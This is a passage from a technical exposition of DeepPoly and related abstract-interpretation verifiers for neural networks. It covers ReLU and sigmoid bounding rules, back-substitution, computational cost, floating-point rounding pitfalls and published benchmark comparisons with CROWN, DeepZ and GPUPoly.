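With slope 1, the lower bound of x7 is x3 + x4, which equals 2·x1 and can be as low as −2. DeepPoly's area rule would then choose slope 1 for x9 as well, because the range [−2, 3] is mostly positive. The margin is x9 + 1, so its lower bound is −1 and the proof fails.

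Slope 1 is sometimes the better choice. For the lower bound of max(0, x3) − x3, slope 1 gives the exact value, 0, while slope 0 gives −2.

The area treats all points of the input interval alike, but the final bound depends on the worst point, and the weights of later layers determine which point that is. If later neurons use only the upper bound for y, the lower slope does not matter. The area rule is a heuristic that a verifier can apply at each neuron without considering the rest of the network. Some later methods instead optimise the slopes for the property to be proved.

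### Sigmoid, tanh and max pooling

Sigmoid and tanh rise everywhere, most steeply at 0, and curve upwards to the left of 0 and downwards to the right. If g is either function and its input x lies in [l, u], the output interval is [g(l), g(u)]. DeepPoly draws the lower line through the left end of the curve, (l, g(l)), and the upper line through the right end, (u, g(u)).

If l is negative and u is positive, both lines have the slope

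λ′ = min( g′(l), g′(u) ),

the smaller of the curve's slopes at the two ends. The curve is at least this steep everywhere in the interval, so a line that starts on it at l cannot rise above it. The same argument, read from right to left, applies to the upper line. These are the parallel lines that DeepZ uses, so DeepPoly's sigmoid rule is no more precise than DeepZ's on an interval that contains 0 in its interior.

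DeepPoly gives a tighter bound when the curve bends in only one direction. If l is positive, the straight line joining the curve's endpoints lies below the curve, and DeepPoly uses it as the lower bound. If u is 0 or negative, that line lies above the curve, and DeepPoly uses it as the upper bound.

The rule is sound but does not always give the steepest valid lines. For the sigmoid on [−1, 5], λ′ is only about 0.007, because the curve is almost flat at 5. The lower line therefore rises from 0.27 to just 0.31, while the sigmoid reaches 0.99. The line joining the two ends of the curve has slope 0.12 and would also be a valid lower bound here.

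Floating-point rounding can make a line cross the curve it should only touch. Singh and colleagues report that this happens frequently for small perturbations. DeepPoly detects these cases and uses the interval bounds instead.

For max pooling, y is the largest of several neurons. If one neuron's lower end exceeds the upper ends of all the others, y always equals that neuron. Otherwise, DeepPoly's linear lower bound for y is the neuron with the highest lower end, and its upper bound is a constant, the highest upper end. With a in [0, 3] and b in [1, 2], this gives b ≤ y ≤ 3.

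The constant upper bound does not relate y to the inputs. Ehlers had already proposed a sloping upper bound for max pooling, which for this example is y ≤ a + b. It is tighter at a = 0.5 and b = 1, where it gives 1.5 instead of 3, but looser at a = 3 and b = 2, where it gives 5 instead of 3.

### What DeepPoly gives up compared with polyhedra

Unlike a polyhedron, DeepPoly cannot store extra inequalities. Octagons and polyhedra get the true maximum of x7 from the inequality x5 + x6 ≤ 2. DeepPoly could store this in the permitted form x6 ≤ 2 − x5, but only by replacing x6 ≤ ½·x4 + 1. The ReLU rule never derives the inequality anyway, because the rule relates x6 only to x4. DeepPoly's upper bound for x7 is therefore 3 instead of 2.

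DeepPoly also lacks three standard operations of the classical domains:

- **Meet.** Intersecting two elements can leave a neuron with two different lower bounds, and there is room for only one. The monograph gives this as the reason why DeepPoly has no best rule for an unstable ReLU: if there were several sound rules, one could always intersect their results to get a better one.
- **Join.** To merge two elements, an analyser would need a linear expression that stays below the neuron's value in both. There are usually many candidates and no best one.
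- **Widening.** The 2019 paper defines none.

A feedforward network has no loops, and DeepPoly's ReLU rule does not treat the two branches separately, so the analysis needs none of the three. However, a verifier that splits an unstable neuron into its two cases after a failed proof has to add a condition such as x3 ≥ 0, which requires extra machinery. The restriction to earlier variables loses no precision at an affine step, because the network computes each neuron from earlier ones.

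Singh, Sarita and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks*, put the full DeepPoly specification at about 20 lines of ConstraintFlow, a language for describing such analyses. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* automatically checks the soundness of rules written in this language, so the designer of a new rule no longer has to write the proof by hand. It uses SMT solvers, which decide whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can hold together.

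### CROWN reaches the same bounds from optimisation

*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN about two months before the DeepPoly paper was published. Neither paper cites the other. CROWN generalises Fast-Lin and does not use the vocabulary of abstract interpretation. It uses binary search to find the largest ε for which it can prove that the class stays the same. For each ε it tries, it bounds every output between two linear functions of the input.

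For an unstable ReLU, CROWN uses the same upper line as DeepPoly and allows any lower slope from 0 to 1. Like DeepPoly, it chooses between 0 and 1 by area, but it measures the area between the lower line and the ReLU itself. Since the upper line is fixed, the two methods make the same choice except in a tie. The survey *SoK* (2020) classes Fast-Lin, CROWN and DeepPoly together as polyhedra abstractions. The 2025 monograph, which both papers' first authors helped write, treats "DeepPoly/CROWN" as one domain.

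CROWN's experiments also show how much the free lower slope is worth. On ReLU networks, Fast-Lin is the special case of CROWN in which the lower line is parallel to the upper one. The table gives the average ε that each method could prove when every pixel may change by up to ε:

| Network | Fast-Lin | CROWN | Gain | Time per image, Fast-Lin | Time per image, CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 4 layers of 1,024 neurons | 0.00823 | 0.00997 | 21% | 1.5 s | 3.6 s |
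| CIFAR-10, 7 layers of 1,024 neurons | 0.00134 | 0.00169 | 26% | 9.0 s | 16.7 s |

CROWN probably takes longer to run than Fast-Lin because its lines can have different slopes, so it has to compute separate coefficients for the upper and lower bounds of an output. Fast-Lin uses parallel lines, which give both bounds the same coefficients, so it computes them only once.

In a tie, when u = −l, DeepPoly uses slope 0 and CROWN uses slope 1. Both x3 and x4 are ties, so CROWN's published rule gives the last row of the slope table, with a lower bound of −1, and fails to prove that the small network is robust. Exact ties should be rare with trained weights, so this example is weak evidence about which method is better in practice.

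CROWN and DeepPoly also use different lines for sigmoid and tanh. If the input interval contains 0, CROWN's upper line starts at the left end of the curve and touches the curve again to the right of 0. Its lower line starts at the right end and touches the curve again to the left of 0. These lines usually fit the curve more closely than DeepPoly's, but they can be less accurate at the ends of the interval. For the sigmoid on [−2, 2], DeepPoly's lower line matches the sigmoid's value of 0.119 at −2, while CROWN's is at 0.064. CROWN's line would also break DeepPoly's invariant, because it allows values below g(l), the lower end of the output interval.

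*Provably Tightest Linear Approximation for Robustness Verification of Sigmoid-like Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) includes an example that allows these two choices to be compared. Its network has two inputs in [−1, 1] and two sigmoid neurons, whose inputs are x1 + x2 and x1 − x2. The closer lines come from the verifier VeriNet and coincide with CROWN's. They bound the margin within [−0.079, 6.073], so the proof fails. The looser lines are the tangents at the two ends of the interval, which are the lines DeepPoly uses when the interval is symmetric, as it is here. They enclose about six times the area, yet they bound the margin within [0.177, 5.817], which is enough to prove robustness.

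The same paper compared VeriNet with DeepCert, another verifier with its own definition of tight bounds, on 20 trained sigmoid-like networks. VeriNet proved a larger average ε on 13 of them and DeepCert on seven, and the two never differed by more than about 3%. The paper proves that one choice of lines is best for the whole network, but only if the network has no negative weights.

CROWN accepts more kinds of input region than DeepPoly, which starts from a box. For example, CROWN can also start from a ball in which the total Euclidean change to the image is at most ε. The maximum of a linear function over this ball has a simple formula, so CROWN doesn't need to enclose the ball in a box. For an image with 784 pixels, the corners of that box would be 28 times as far from the centre as the surface of the ball. CROWN can also use quadratic bounds instead of linear ones.

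DeepPoly has rules for max pooling, and Singh and colleagues tested it on convolutional networks, while CROWN's 2018 experiments used only fully connected ones. Like DeepZ, DeepPoly stores each coefficient as a small interval and rounds outwards, so its proofs remain valid in floating-point arithmetic. CROWN's derivation assumes exact real numbers.

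## Computing the bounds by back-substitution

DeepPoly's ReLU rule needs the range of a neuron's input to set its two bounding lines, and the final check needs a range for every margin. The analyser computes these ranges by back-substitution, working backwards from a neuron's linear bound to the network's inputs. This step takes most of DeepPoly's running time and makes the analysis more precise than intervals.

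### One step of the algorithm

Suppose the analyser is looking for a lower bound for a neuron and already knows that the neuron is at least

v + Σ_j w_j·x_j.

It replaces each x_j by one of that neuron's own linear bounds. If w_j is positive, the term w_j·x_j is smallest when x_j is smallest, so the analyser uses the lower bound L_j. If w_j is negative, it uses the upper bound U_j. The new expression is

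v + Σ_j ( max(0, w_j)·L_j + min(0, w_j)·U_j ).

For an upper bound, L_j and U_j are swapped. The inputs' linear bounds are constants, such as −1 and 1, so the last substitution leaves a single number, which the analyser stores as an endpoint of the neuron's interval.

Each step is sound because neither kind of replacement can raise the expression at any point of the abstract element.

After each step, the analyser adds up the coefficients of each variable, and terms with opposite signs cancel. Interval analysis cannot do this because it has replaced every variable with a pair of numbers.

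The formula replaces all variables at once, which makes no difference in a plain layered network because they all belong to the same layer. But some networks have skip connections, which pass a layer's values directly to a much later layer. Suppose the small network had another neuron computing x9 − x5. Since x9 equals x7, which is x5 + x6, the difference is x6 and can't be negative. An analyser that always replaces the highest-numbered neuron first goes from x9 − x5 to x7 − x5 and then to x6, and gets the exact lower bound, 0. An analyser that replaces everything at once swaps x5 for ½·x3 + 1 before it can cancel with the x5 in x7, and gets a lower bound of −2.

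Both answers are sound. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* therefore lets a designer choose the order of replacement separately from the abstract transformer, and one soundness proof covers every order. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (Müller, Serre and colleagues, 2020) avoids the problem by substituting through the two branches separately and adding the coefficients where the branches meet.

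### A whole layer as a matrix product

An analyser can process all neurons of a layer together. Let M be a matrix with one row for each neuron to be bounded and one column for each neuron in the layer that the expressions currently mention, and let the vector m hold the constants. If the current layer is affine, y = W·z + b, its upper and lower bounds are the same, so signs play no role:

M·y + m = (M·W)·z + (M·b + m).

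At a ReLU layer the signs matter. Write M⁺ for the matrix that keeps only the positive entries of M, and M⁻ for the one that keeps only the negative entries. The diagonal matrices D_L and D_U hold the slopes of the lower and upper lines, and d_U holds the constants of the upper lines (DeepPoly's lower lines have none). For upper bounds, the step is

M′ = M⁺·D_U + M⁻·D_L, m′ = m + M⁺·d_U.

In the small network, x7 = x5 + x6 and x8 = x5 − x6, so M has the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1). Both upper lines have slope ½ and constant 1, and both lower lines have slope 0. The ReLU step gives the rows (½, ½) and (½, 0), with constants 2 and 1. Multiplying by the weights of the first layer gives (1, 0) and (½, ½), so

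x7 ≤ x1 + 2 and x8 ≤ ½·x1 + ½·x2 + 1.

The 0 in the row for x7 is the coefficient of x2, which has cancelled.

The last step is to insert the input region. If each input may differ by at most ε from its value in the centre x₀, the largest value of a·x + c is a·x₀ + c plus ε times the sum of the absolute coefficients. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) gives the general formula, in which the kind of region affects only how the length of a is measured. For a Euclidean ball of radius ε, this length is the square root of the sum of the squared coefficients. The upper bound for x8 is therefore 2 on the square and about 1.71 on the disc of radius 1 inside it.

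### The small network, up to its outputs

The upper bound for x7 is x1 + 2, which is at most 3. The analyser replaces x5 and x6 by 0 to get a lower bound of 0, so x7 lies in [0, 3]. The next ReLUs then get the linear bounds listed earlier, with x7 as both bounds for x9, and 0 and ½·x8 + 1 as the lower and upper bounds for x10.

The upper bound for x11 takes five expressions. The last column shows what the analyser would get by stopping there and inserting the intervals of the remaining variables:

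| Expression in | Upper bound for x11 | Value with intervals inserted |
|---|---|---|
| x9, x10 | x9 + x10 + 1 | 6 |
| x7, x8 | x7 + ½·x8 + 2 | 6 |
| x5, x6 | 1.5·x5 + 0.5·x6 + 2 | 6 |
| x3, x4 | 0.75·x3 + 0.25·x4 + 4 | 6 |
| x1, x2 | x1 + 0.5·x2 + 4 | 5.5 |

The upper bound doesn't improve until the last step, where part of the coefficient of x2 cancels. The lower bound is simpler. We replace x10 with 0, x9 with x7, x7 with x5 + x6, and finally x5 and x6 with 0. This leaves only the constant 1, so x11 lies in [1, 5.5].

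Since x12 is a copy of x10, its lower bound is 0. Its upper bound is ½·x8 + 1, which becomes ½·x5 − ½·x6 + 1 after substituting for x8. Because x5 has a positive coefficient and x6 a negative one, the analyser uses the linear upper bound for x5 and the lower bound of 0 for x6. This gives ¼·x1 + ¼·x2 + 1.5, which is at most 2.

### Why the margin must be a neuron of its own

Subtracting the two output ranges puts the margin x11 − x12 in [−1, 5.5], which proves nothing. DeepPoly instead adds a thirteenth assignment, x13 = x11 − x12, and back-substitutes it like any other affine neuron. The first step gives

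(x9 + x10 + 1) − x10 = x9 + 1.

Further substitution changes the lower bound to x7 + 1, then to x5 + x6 + 1, and finally to 1. The upper bound becomes x1 + 3, which is at most 4. The margin lies in [1, 4], so the network is robust on the whole square.

Subtracting the finished linear bounds, instead of first turning them into plain numbers, does not fix the failure. Back-substitution gives x11 ≥ 1 and x12 ≤ ¼·x1 + ¼·x2 + 1.5, and the difference between these two bounds can still be −1, because the analyser has already replaced x10 by its lower bound in one calculation and by its upper bound in the other. The x10 terms can cancel only while x10 is still in both expressions, so the analyser has to start with a single expression for the margin.

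*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) writes all the margins of a classifier as one extra affine layer at the end of the network. The same method works for any other property that compares a weighted sum of outputs with a constant.

### DeepPoly next to the other domains

The table collects the upper bounds for x7 from all the domains. The last column adds the program that computes a = 2x and then c = a − 2x, for x in [−1, 1]. DeepPoly gets c exactly right, because one substitution turns a − 2x into 2x − 2x:

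| Domain | Upper bound for x7 | Range of c |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 2 | 0 |
| Polyhedra | 2 | 0 |
| Octagons, best rules | 2 | [−2, 2] |
| DeepPoly | 3 | 0 |
| Zonotopes (DeepZ) | 3 | 0 |
| Intervals | 4 | [−4, 4] |

*Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* describes DeepPoly as more precise than octagons, zones and zonotopes on neural networks. This isn't true of every network, since octagons are more precise on x7, but it may well be a fair description of trained networks, whose weights are almost never exactly 1 or −1. DeepPoly's advantage is that it represents affine steps exactly for any weights, as polyhedra do, while keeping computation within a fixed polynomial bound.

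The excess of 1 in the bound for x7 comes entirely from the ReLU rule. Back-substitution adds no error because it finds the true maximum over the abstract element. In the 2019 definition, once the earlier neurons are fixed, only a neuron's own two linear bounds limit it, so the highest-numbered neuron can always reach whichever bound the analyser uses.

That changes if the intervals contain facts that the linear bounds lack. Müller and colleagues treat back-substitution as an approximate solver for a linear program constrained by both. Their analyser substitutes the intervals after every step and keeps the tightest resulting bound.

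This can make a failed proof succeed. With lower slope 1 for x5 and x6, plain back-substitution gives the margin a lower bound of −1. But interval analysis shows that x5 and x6 are never negative, so inserting their intervals into x5 + x6 gives x7 ≥ 0. Since the margin is x9 + 1 and x9 equals x7, the lower bound is 1 again. Checking these intermediate values takes very little computation, so it is worth implementing.

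### The cost of a bound

Take a network with L layers of at most n_max neurons each. To carry one neuron's expression back across an affine layer, the analyser multiplies up to n_max coefficients by up to n_max weights each. A ReLU layer needs only about n_max multiplications, since each ReLU depends on a single earlier neuron. The cost for one neuron is therefore of order

n_max²·L.

For a network with L layers of at most n_max neurons each, the analysis takes on the order of n_max³·L² time. One factor of L arises because the analyser starts a new back-substitution at every layer. The lines that bound each ReLU depend on its input range, so the analyser must compute that range before it can bound later layers.

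For a network with 1,000 inputs and ten layers of 1,000 neurons, back-substitution takes 45 matrix products of a billion multiplications each for the lower bounds and the same again for the upper bounds, or 90 billion multiplications in total. At ten billion per second, that takes nine seconds. Evaluating the network once takes ten million multiplications, so DeepPoly needs about as much computation as 9,000 evaluations, compared with two for intervals. A single full closure of an octagon over only two adjacent layers takes 64 billion steps.

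DeepZ propagates zonotopes forwards and crosses each affine layer only once, but its expressions grow with every unstable neuron. In the worst case, when most neurons are unstable, its running time is also of order n_max³·L².

These limits are pessimistic for convolutional networks. Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* with a row of seven inputs, a convolution with three weights, a ReLU layer and another convolution with three weights. The bound for an output starts with three nonzero coefficients, still has three after the ReLU layer, and has five when it reaches the inputs. The positions of the zeros depend only on the architecture, so an analyser can work them out once and reuse them for every image. The number of nonzero coefficients grows as back-substitution moves towards the inputs, so the saving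 shrinks in the early layers of a deep network.

The neurons of one layer can be processed in parallel because each back-substitution uses only the bounds of earlier layers. This makes the calculation well suited to graphics processors. The layers must still be processed in order.

### Stopping early

An analyser can stop back-substitution at any layer and insert the intervals it has already computed there. The resulting bounds are sound but usually looser. In the DeepPoly paper, Singh and colleagues suggest trading precision for speed by stopping early in this way or by running the full procedure for only some neurons.

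How much precision early stopping loses depends on the network. In the small example network, stopping even one step before the inputs gives a bound of 4 for x7, no better than interval analysis. In *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks*, Singh and colleagues varied the number of layers used in back-substitution on 32 image classifiers. Precision generally kept improving with more layers on networks with standard training, but levelled off after an initial rise on networks trained against adversarial attacks.

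Another shortcut is to store each neuron's finished bounds in terms of the inputs and reuse them in later layers. Each layer then needs only one matrix product per bound, which removes a factor of L from the total. However, variables can no longer cancel between the stored expressions, just as x10 did not cancel when the finished bounds for x11 and x12 were subtracted. The same paper tested a related variant, ReuseCert, which caches expressions from earlier back-substitutions. It was faster than DeepPoly on 24 of the 32 networks, but its average precision was 53%, compared with 74% for DeepPoly.

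Müller and colleagues found a way to stop back-substitution early without losing precision. It can stop once the bounds on a ReLU's input are both non-negative or both non-positive, because the ReLU's linear bounds are then exact and a tighter interval would not change them. In the small network, the intervals of x5 and x6 are enough to prove that x7 is never negative. The analyser can leave x7 with the loose interval [0, 4] and still get [1, 4] for the margin, because back-substitution for the margin replaces x7 with its linear expression and does not use its interval.

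### Rounding errors

Everything so far assumes exact real arithmetic, but a computer rounds after almost every operation. Rounding affects a robustness proof both when the analyser computes the bounds and when the network classifies an image.

DeepPoly's outward-rounded interval coefficients, [w⁻, w⁺], account for the analyser's own rounding errors, but they complicate the choice of bounds in back-substitution. The analyser uses L_j if the whole interval is at or above zero and U_j if it is at or below zero. Sometimes the interval contains both signs, typically because two terms should have cancelled exactly but left something like [−10⁻¹⁷, 10⁻¹⁷]. The sign of the true coefficient is then unknown, so the analyser cannot safely choose either linear bound and uses the numerical range of x_j instead. If x_j lies in [0, 3], this loosens the bound by at most 3·10⁻¹⁷.

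To account for rounding in the network's own arithmetic, Müller and colleagues also move each term of a sum outwards to the next floating-point number. They report that the two measures together double memory use and more than double the number of operations.

Many tools do not account for floating-point rounding. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, lists α,β-CROWN (a successor of CROWN) and Marabou among the verifiers that assume real arithmetic for both the network and the verifier's own computations. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) showed that someone who can change a network's architecture or weights can use rounding to make CROWN give wrong results.

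Murray's own attack targeted a formally verified certifier that bounds how fast a network's outputs can change. The certifier computes in exact fractions, so the only rounding left was the network's. Murray added a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of an MNIST network and subtracted the effect again in the output layer. In real arithmetic this changes almost nothing. But near a million, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are 1/16 apart, so rounding can erase the small differences that decide the class. The altered network still classified 98.33% of the test images correctly, and the certifier still declared 9,549 of 10,000 images robust. For 24 of those 9,549, Murray found another image within the certified region that the network put in a different class.

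The same search found no such pair on the three unaltered networks. Ignoring the network's rounding is therefore probably harmless in practice for an honestly trained network and a test image, but a result that ignores it isn't a proof.

Accounting for the rounding can be expensive, depending on the number format. Murray ran the graphics-processor version of DeepPoly on five fully connected classifiers. The table gives the percentage of test images that the network classified correctly and DeepPoly proved robust:

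| Dataset | Network in 64-bit arithmetic | Network in 32-bit, analysis in 64-bit | Both in 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.09 | 96.73 | 90.46 |
| Fashion MNIST | 49.43 | 17.49 | 0.02 |
| CIFAR-10 | 41.26 | 3.00 | 0.02 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 74.46 | 52.13 | 0.00 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 54.54 | 0.69 | 0.00 |

The 64-bit results are the same as with no rounding. The middle column favors DeepPoly, because Murray's modification accounts for the 32-bit rounding of products but not fully for that of sums. Murray attributes the losses to the allowance DeepPoly makes for rounding error at each product, since these allowances multiply as back-substitution passes through wide, deep networks. Murray's certifier instead bounds the total rounding error once and subtracts that bound from the margin. It kept at least 98% of its proofs on four of the five models and 77% on CIFAR-10. In principle,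 one could subtract the same bound from a DeepPoly margin computed for exact arithmetic.

A proof that holds in one number format may not hold in another. The sum 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 1 in 64-bit arithmetic but 0 in 32-bit, where rounding loses the 1. Szász and colleagues used this sum as a hidden switch in an MNIST network that classified 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit. DeepPoly, running in 64-bit, did not detect the switch, and neither did any other verifier they tried.

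The order in which terms are added can matter in the same way. Müller and colleagues say that their intervals cover every order the hardware might use. Szász and colleagues dispute such claims in general. They prove that an interval computed in one order can miss results that another order produces, and the original DeepPoly failed one of their three tests of this. In their view, bounds of this type cover a deployed network if its order of operations is fixed and the analyser follows the same order, precision and rounding rules.

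## What the measurements show about precision, speed and size

The small network shows where each domain gains and loses precision, but trained networks are a better test. The 2019 paper measured DeepPoly on them for the first time, and later tools have run the same analysis on networks about 150 times as large.

### The 2019 evaluation

In the DeepPoly paper, Singh and colleagues took the first 100 test images of MNIST and of CIFAR-10 and kept those that a network classified correctly. They then tested whether the analyser could prove local robustness for each image at several values of ε. They used 13 network designs with 610 to 88,500 hidden units.

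DeepPoly had three competitors: AI2 with zonotopes, Fast-Lin and DeepZ. All four ran only on the smallest MNIST network, where DeepPoly was the fastest and proved the most properties. The remaining experiments compare DeepPoly with DeepZ alone, whose bounds on fully connected ReLU networks are the same as Fast-Lin's. These are the results on fully connected networks:

| Network | Hidden units | ε | Proved by DeepZ | Proved by DeepPoly |
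|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ReLU, 9 layers | 1,810 | 0.01 | 46% | 69% |
| MNIST, ReLU, 4 layers | 4,106 | 0.01 | 58% | 79% |
| MNIST, sigmoid | 3,010 | 0.03 | 23% | 80% |
| MNIST, tanh | 3,010 | 0.015 | 1% | 94% |
| CIFAR-10, ReLU, 6 layers | 610 | 0.001 | 42% | 65% |
| CIFAR-10, ReLU, 9 layers | 1,810 | 0.001 | 33% | 53% |
| CIFAR-10, ReLU, 7 layers | 7,178 | 0.001 | 64% | 84% |

DeepPoly was also faster on all of these networks, by up to four times on MNIST and up to seven times on CIFAR-10. On the two MNIST networks with counts of unstable neurons, DeepPoly left fewer of them than DeepZ, which also helps the analysis of later layers.

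The tanh result is surprising because DeepPoly and DeepZ use the same two lines whenever a neuron's input range has 0 in its interior. The difference between them should therefore start at neurons whose range lies on one side of 0, where DeepPoly has a tighter line. It can then grow from layer to layer, because tighter ranges lead to tighter lines.

A comparison at a single ε can also make a moderate gain look very large. The CROWN experiments measured the largest provable ε, and on an MNIST network with four layers of 1,024 neurons, CROWN's was 21% larger than Fast-Lin's. The second network in the table has the same layout and was tested at ε = 0.01, which is close to the averages in those experiments. Many images are probably near their largest provable ε at that value, so slightly tighter bounds let the verifier prove robustness for many more of them.

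These percentages also don't show what share of the true properties either analyser proved. If DeepPoly proves 69% of the properties, some of the other 31% may be false because the network misclassifies the image after a small change.

### Where DeepZ did as well or better

The DeepPoly paper describes its analyser as "always more precise than all three competing tools" on its benchmarks, but its results include exceptions. On a convolutional MNIST network with 3,604 hidden units, trained with DiffAI, DeepZ proved slightly more properties than DeepPoly for ε up to 0.10. At 0.12, DeepPoly proved 70% and DeepZ 53%. On a small convolutional CIFAR-10 network, also trained with DiffAI, DeepZ proved more properties than DeepPoly at 0.008 but fewer at 0.012.

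DiffAI uses zonotopes during training, which may have favoured DeepZ here. The exceptions also fit the theory, since neither of the two domains is always more precise than the other.

On the large convolutional networks, all trained with DiffAI, DeepPoly gained little precision at small ε and took much longer:

| Network | ε | Proved by DeepPoly | Difference from DeepZ | Time per image | Compared with DeepZ |
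|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 34,688 units | 0.1 | 97% | none | 50 s | 10 times slower |
| MNIST, 34,688 units | 0.2 | 78% | −1 point | 61 s | 9 times slower |
| MNIST, 34,688 units | 0.3 | 43% | +6 points | 88 s | 5 times slower |
| MNIST, 88,500 units | 0.1 | 97% | none | 400 s | 3 times slower |
| CIFAR-10, 62,464 units | 0.006 | 52% | +2 points | 322 s | 8 times slower |
| CIFAR-10, 62,464 units | 0.008 | 40% | +7 points | 331 s | 7 times slower |

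Each row covers at most 100 images, so a difference of one percentage point is about one image. DeepPoly's advantage is clear only at the largest ε for each network, where the bounds are loosest and precision matters most.

Singh and colleagues attribute the slowdown to the many zero coefficients in convolutional layers, which their zonotope code exploited better than their DeepPoly code did.

### Proving robustness to rotation

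The same paper gives what its authors believed was the first proof that a network withstands rotations with interpolation. Rotating an image moves most pixels to positions between the original grid points, so the rotation algorithm computes each new pixel as a weighted average of its neighbours. The rotated images form a curved set, but DeepPoly has to start from a box.

The team therefore ran an ordinary interval analysis on the rotation algorithm, with the angle as an interval. This gives a range for each pixel of the rotated image, and the ranges form a box that DeepPoly can analyse. If the range of angles is wide, the box also contains a huge number of images that no rotation produces.

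The test case was one image of a 3 and the MNIST network with 610 hidden units. Each pixel could first change by up to 0.001, and the image could then turn by any angle from −45 to 65 degrees. The team split this range into batches, with one box per batch. To make each box tighter, they split the batch again, ran the interval analysis on every part, and took the smallest box around the results. They report four attempts:

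| Batches | Parts per batch | Time for the rotation | Time for the network | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 s | 1.9 s | no |
| 1 | 10,000 | 22.2 s | 1.8 s | no |
| 220 | 1 | 1.2 s | 5 min 51 s | no |
| 220 | 300 | 2 min 29 s | 5 min 30 s | yes |

The proof needed both kinds of splitting. The second attempt failed because no single box describes 110 degrees of rotation well, even though the box it used was nearly as tight as possible. The third attempt used boxes that each covered only half a degree, but it failed because interval arithmetic made some of the pixel ranges too wide.

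The rotation analysis covers every real angle in the range, which testing at 220 angles would not do, but it took eight minutes for one image on the smallest network. It still relies on the interval domain and its join, which suit the rotation algorithm well because that algorithm is an ordinary program.

### What nobody measured in 2019

The DeepPoly paper's experiments do not include octagons or polyhedra. Neither do later evaluations of DeepPoly by Müller and colleagues in 2020 and by Singh and colleagues in 2026, although the 2026 evaluation covers eight analyses.

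Gehr and colleagues tried polyhedra with AI2 but abandoned the attempt because it took days. The closest evidence on octagons comes from related problems, where Bak and colleagues tested octatopes and Goubault and colleagues tested tropical polyhedra.

*Outside the Box* (2019) used octagons on an MNIST network to detect unfamiliar inputs rather than to prove robustness. Its method draws a shape around the values that a layer takes on familiar inputs and gives a warning when a new input produces values outside it. An octagon is tighter than a box, so it can catch more unfamiliar inputs but can also raise more false alarms. The method only needs to store the octagon and test whether a point lies in it, so it avoids pushing the octagon through weights and ReLUs, the step that causes difficulties in a robustness proof.

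The case against octagons on trained networks therefore rests mainly on argument rather than measurement. The argument about size is strong, because we can calculate how large the matrix would be for 88,500 neurons. The argument about precision relies on small examples with awkward weights or long sums, which show how octagons can lose precision but not how often they would do so on a trained network.

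Testing octagons on the smallest network would have been feasible. The network has 784 inputs and layers of about 100 neurons, so an octagon over the inputs and the first layer has about 884 variables. Its matrix takes 25 MB, and a full closure needs about 5.5 billion steps, which would take roughly half a second at ten billion steps per second. Even with one closure for each of 100 unstable neurons, the first layer would take less than a minute. Singh and colleagues also built DeepPoly on ELINA, which already contained a fast octagon implementation.

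Octagons would probably have proved fewer properties than DeepPoly, because every neuron in this network adds up at least 100 terms with arbitrary weights. This is a prediction, and measured results for octagons would have been better evidence.

### Moving the analysis to graphics processors

DeepPoly's 400 seconds per image on its largest network left a lot of room for improvement. Müller and colleagues built GPUPoly, which runs the same analysis on a graphics processor and has the same precision. They compared it with the parallel version for ordinary processors on 500 images per dataset. The table gives median times:

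| Network | Neurons | Training | Proved | Ordinary processor | GPUPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 3,010 | standard | 334 of 493 | 8.3 s | 9.1 ms |
| MNIST, convolutional | 48,000 | DiffAI | 441 of 487 | 12 s | 0.5 ms |
| MNIST, convolutional | 88,000 | standard | 428 of 495 | 271 s | 266 ms |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 230,000 | DiffAI | 138 of 232 | 309 s | 4.5 ms |

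The speedup ranges from about 900 times in the first row to 68,000 times in the last. Faster hardware explains only part of this. GPUPoly also saves work by stopping early at stable neurons, and training with DiffAI tends to make most neurons stable. This is probably why the network with 230,000 neurons took much less time than the one with 88,000.

GPUPoly also avoids multiplying by the zeros in convolutional layers. For each neuron it works out the dependence set, the block of earlier neurons that can influence it. If the block is W neurons wide in one layer, and that layer has filters of width f that move s positions at a time, then the block in the layer before has width

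(W − 1)·s + f.

With filters of width 3 that move one position at a time, the block of nonzero coefficients for a single neuron grows to width 3, 5, 7 and so on, reaching 21 after ten layers. In a layer of 32 by 32 positions, that block covers 441 of the 1,024, so more than half of the coefficients are still zero. GPUPoly packs the rest into small dense matrices, which graphics processors multiply quickly.

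Müller and colleagues point out that one can also implement DeepPoly with a general machine-learning library such as PyTorch, but the versions available in 2020 ran out of memory at about 170,000 neurons. One of them, auto_LiRPA, a library for computing linear bounds, now stores the coefficients of a convolution as small patches and can handle much larger networks.

### Neuton and Scepter

Hand-written tools like these support a fixed set of analyses. In *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks*, Singh and colleagues introduced Neuton, which instead generates the code from a short specification in ConstraintFlow. A designer writes rules for one neuron, and Neuton turns them into operations on whole layers. The team used it to run eight analyses on 32 networks. One of them, a new variant called SkipPoly, matched DeepPoly's precision on all 32 and was at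 least as fast on half.

Neuton depends heavily on its storage format. Without this format and its other optimisations, the generated code was 30 times slower on average, and it crashed or timed out on many networks. The format divides a large coefficient matrix into blocks that follow the layers, and stores each block according to its structure:

- A convolution uses the same few weights at every position, so one copy of them is enough.
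- The slopes of the lines for a ReLU layer form a diagonal matrix, so the diagonal alone is enough.
- Multiplying a convolution by these slopes leaves the zeros in place but ends the repetition, because each neuron has its own slope. For a layer of 32 by 32 positions, the product takes 1,024 times as much storage as the original weights.

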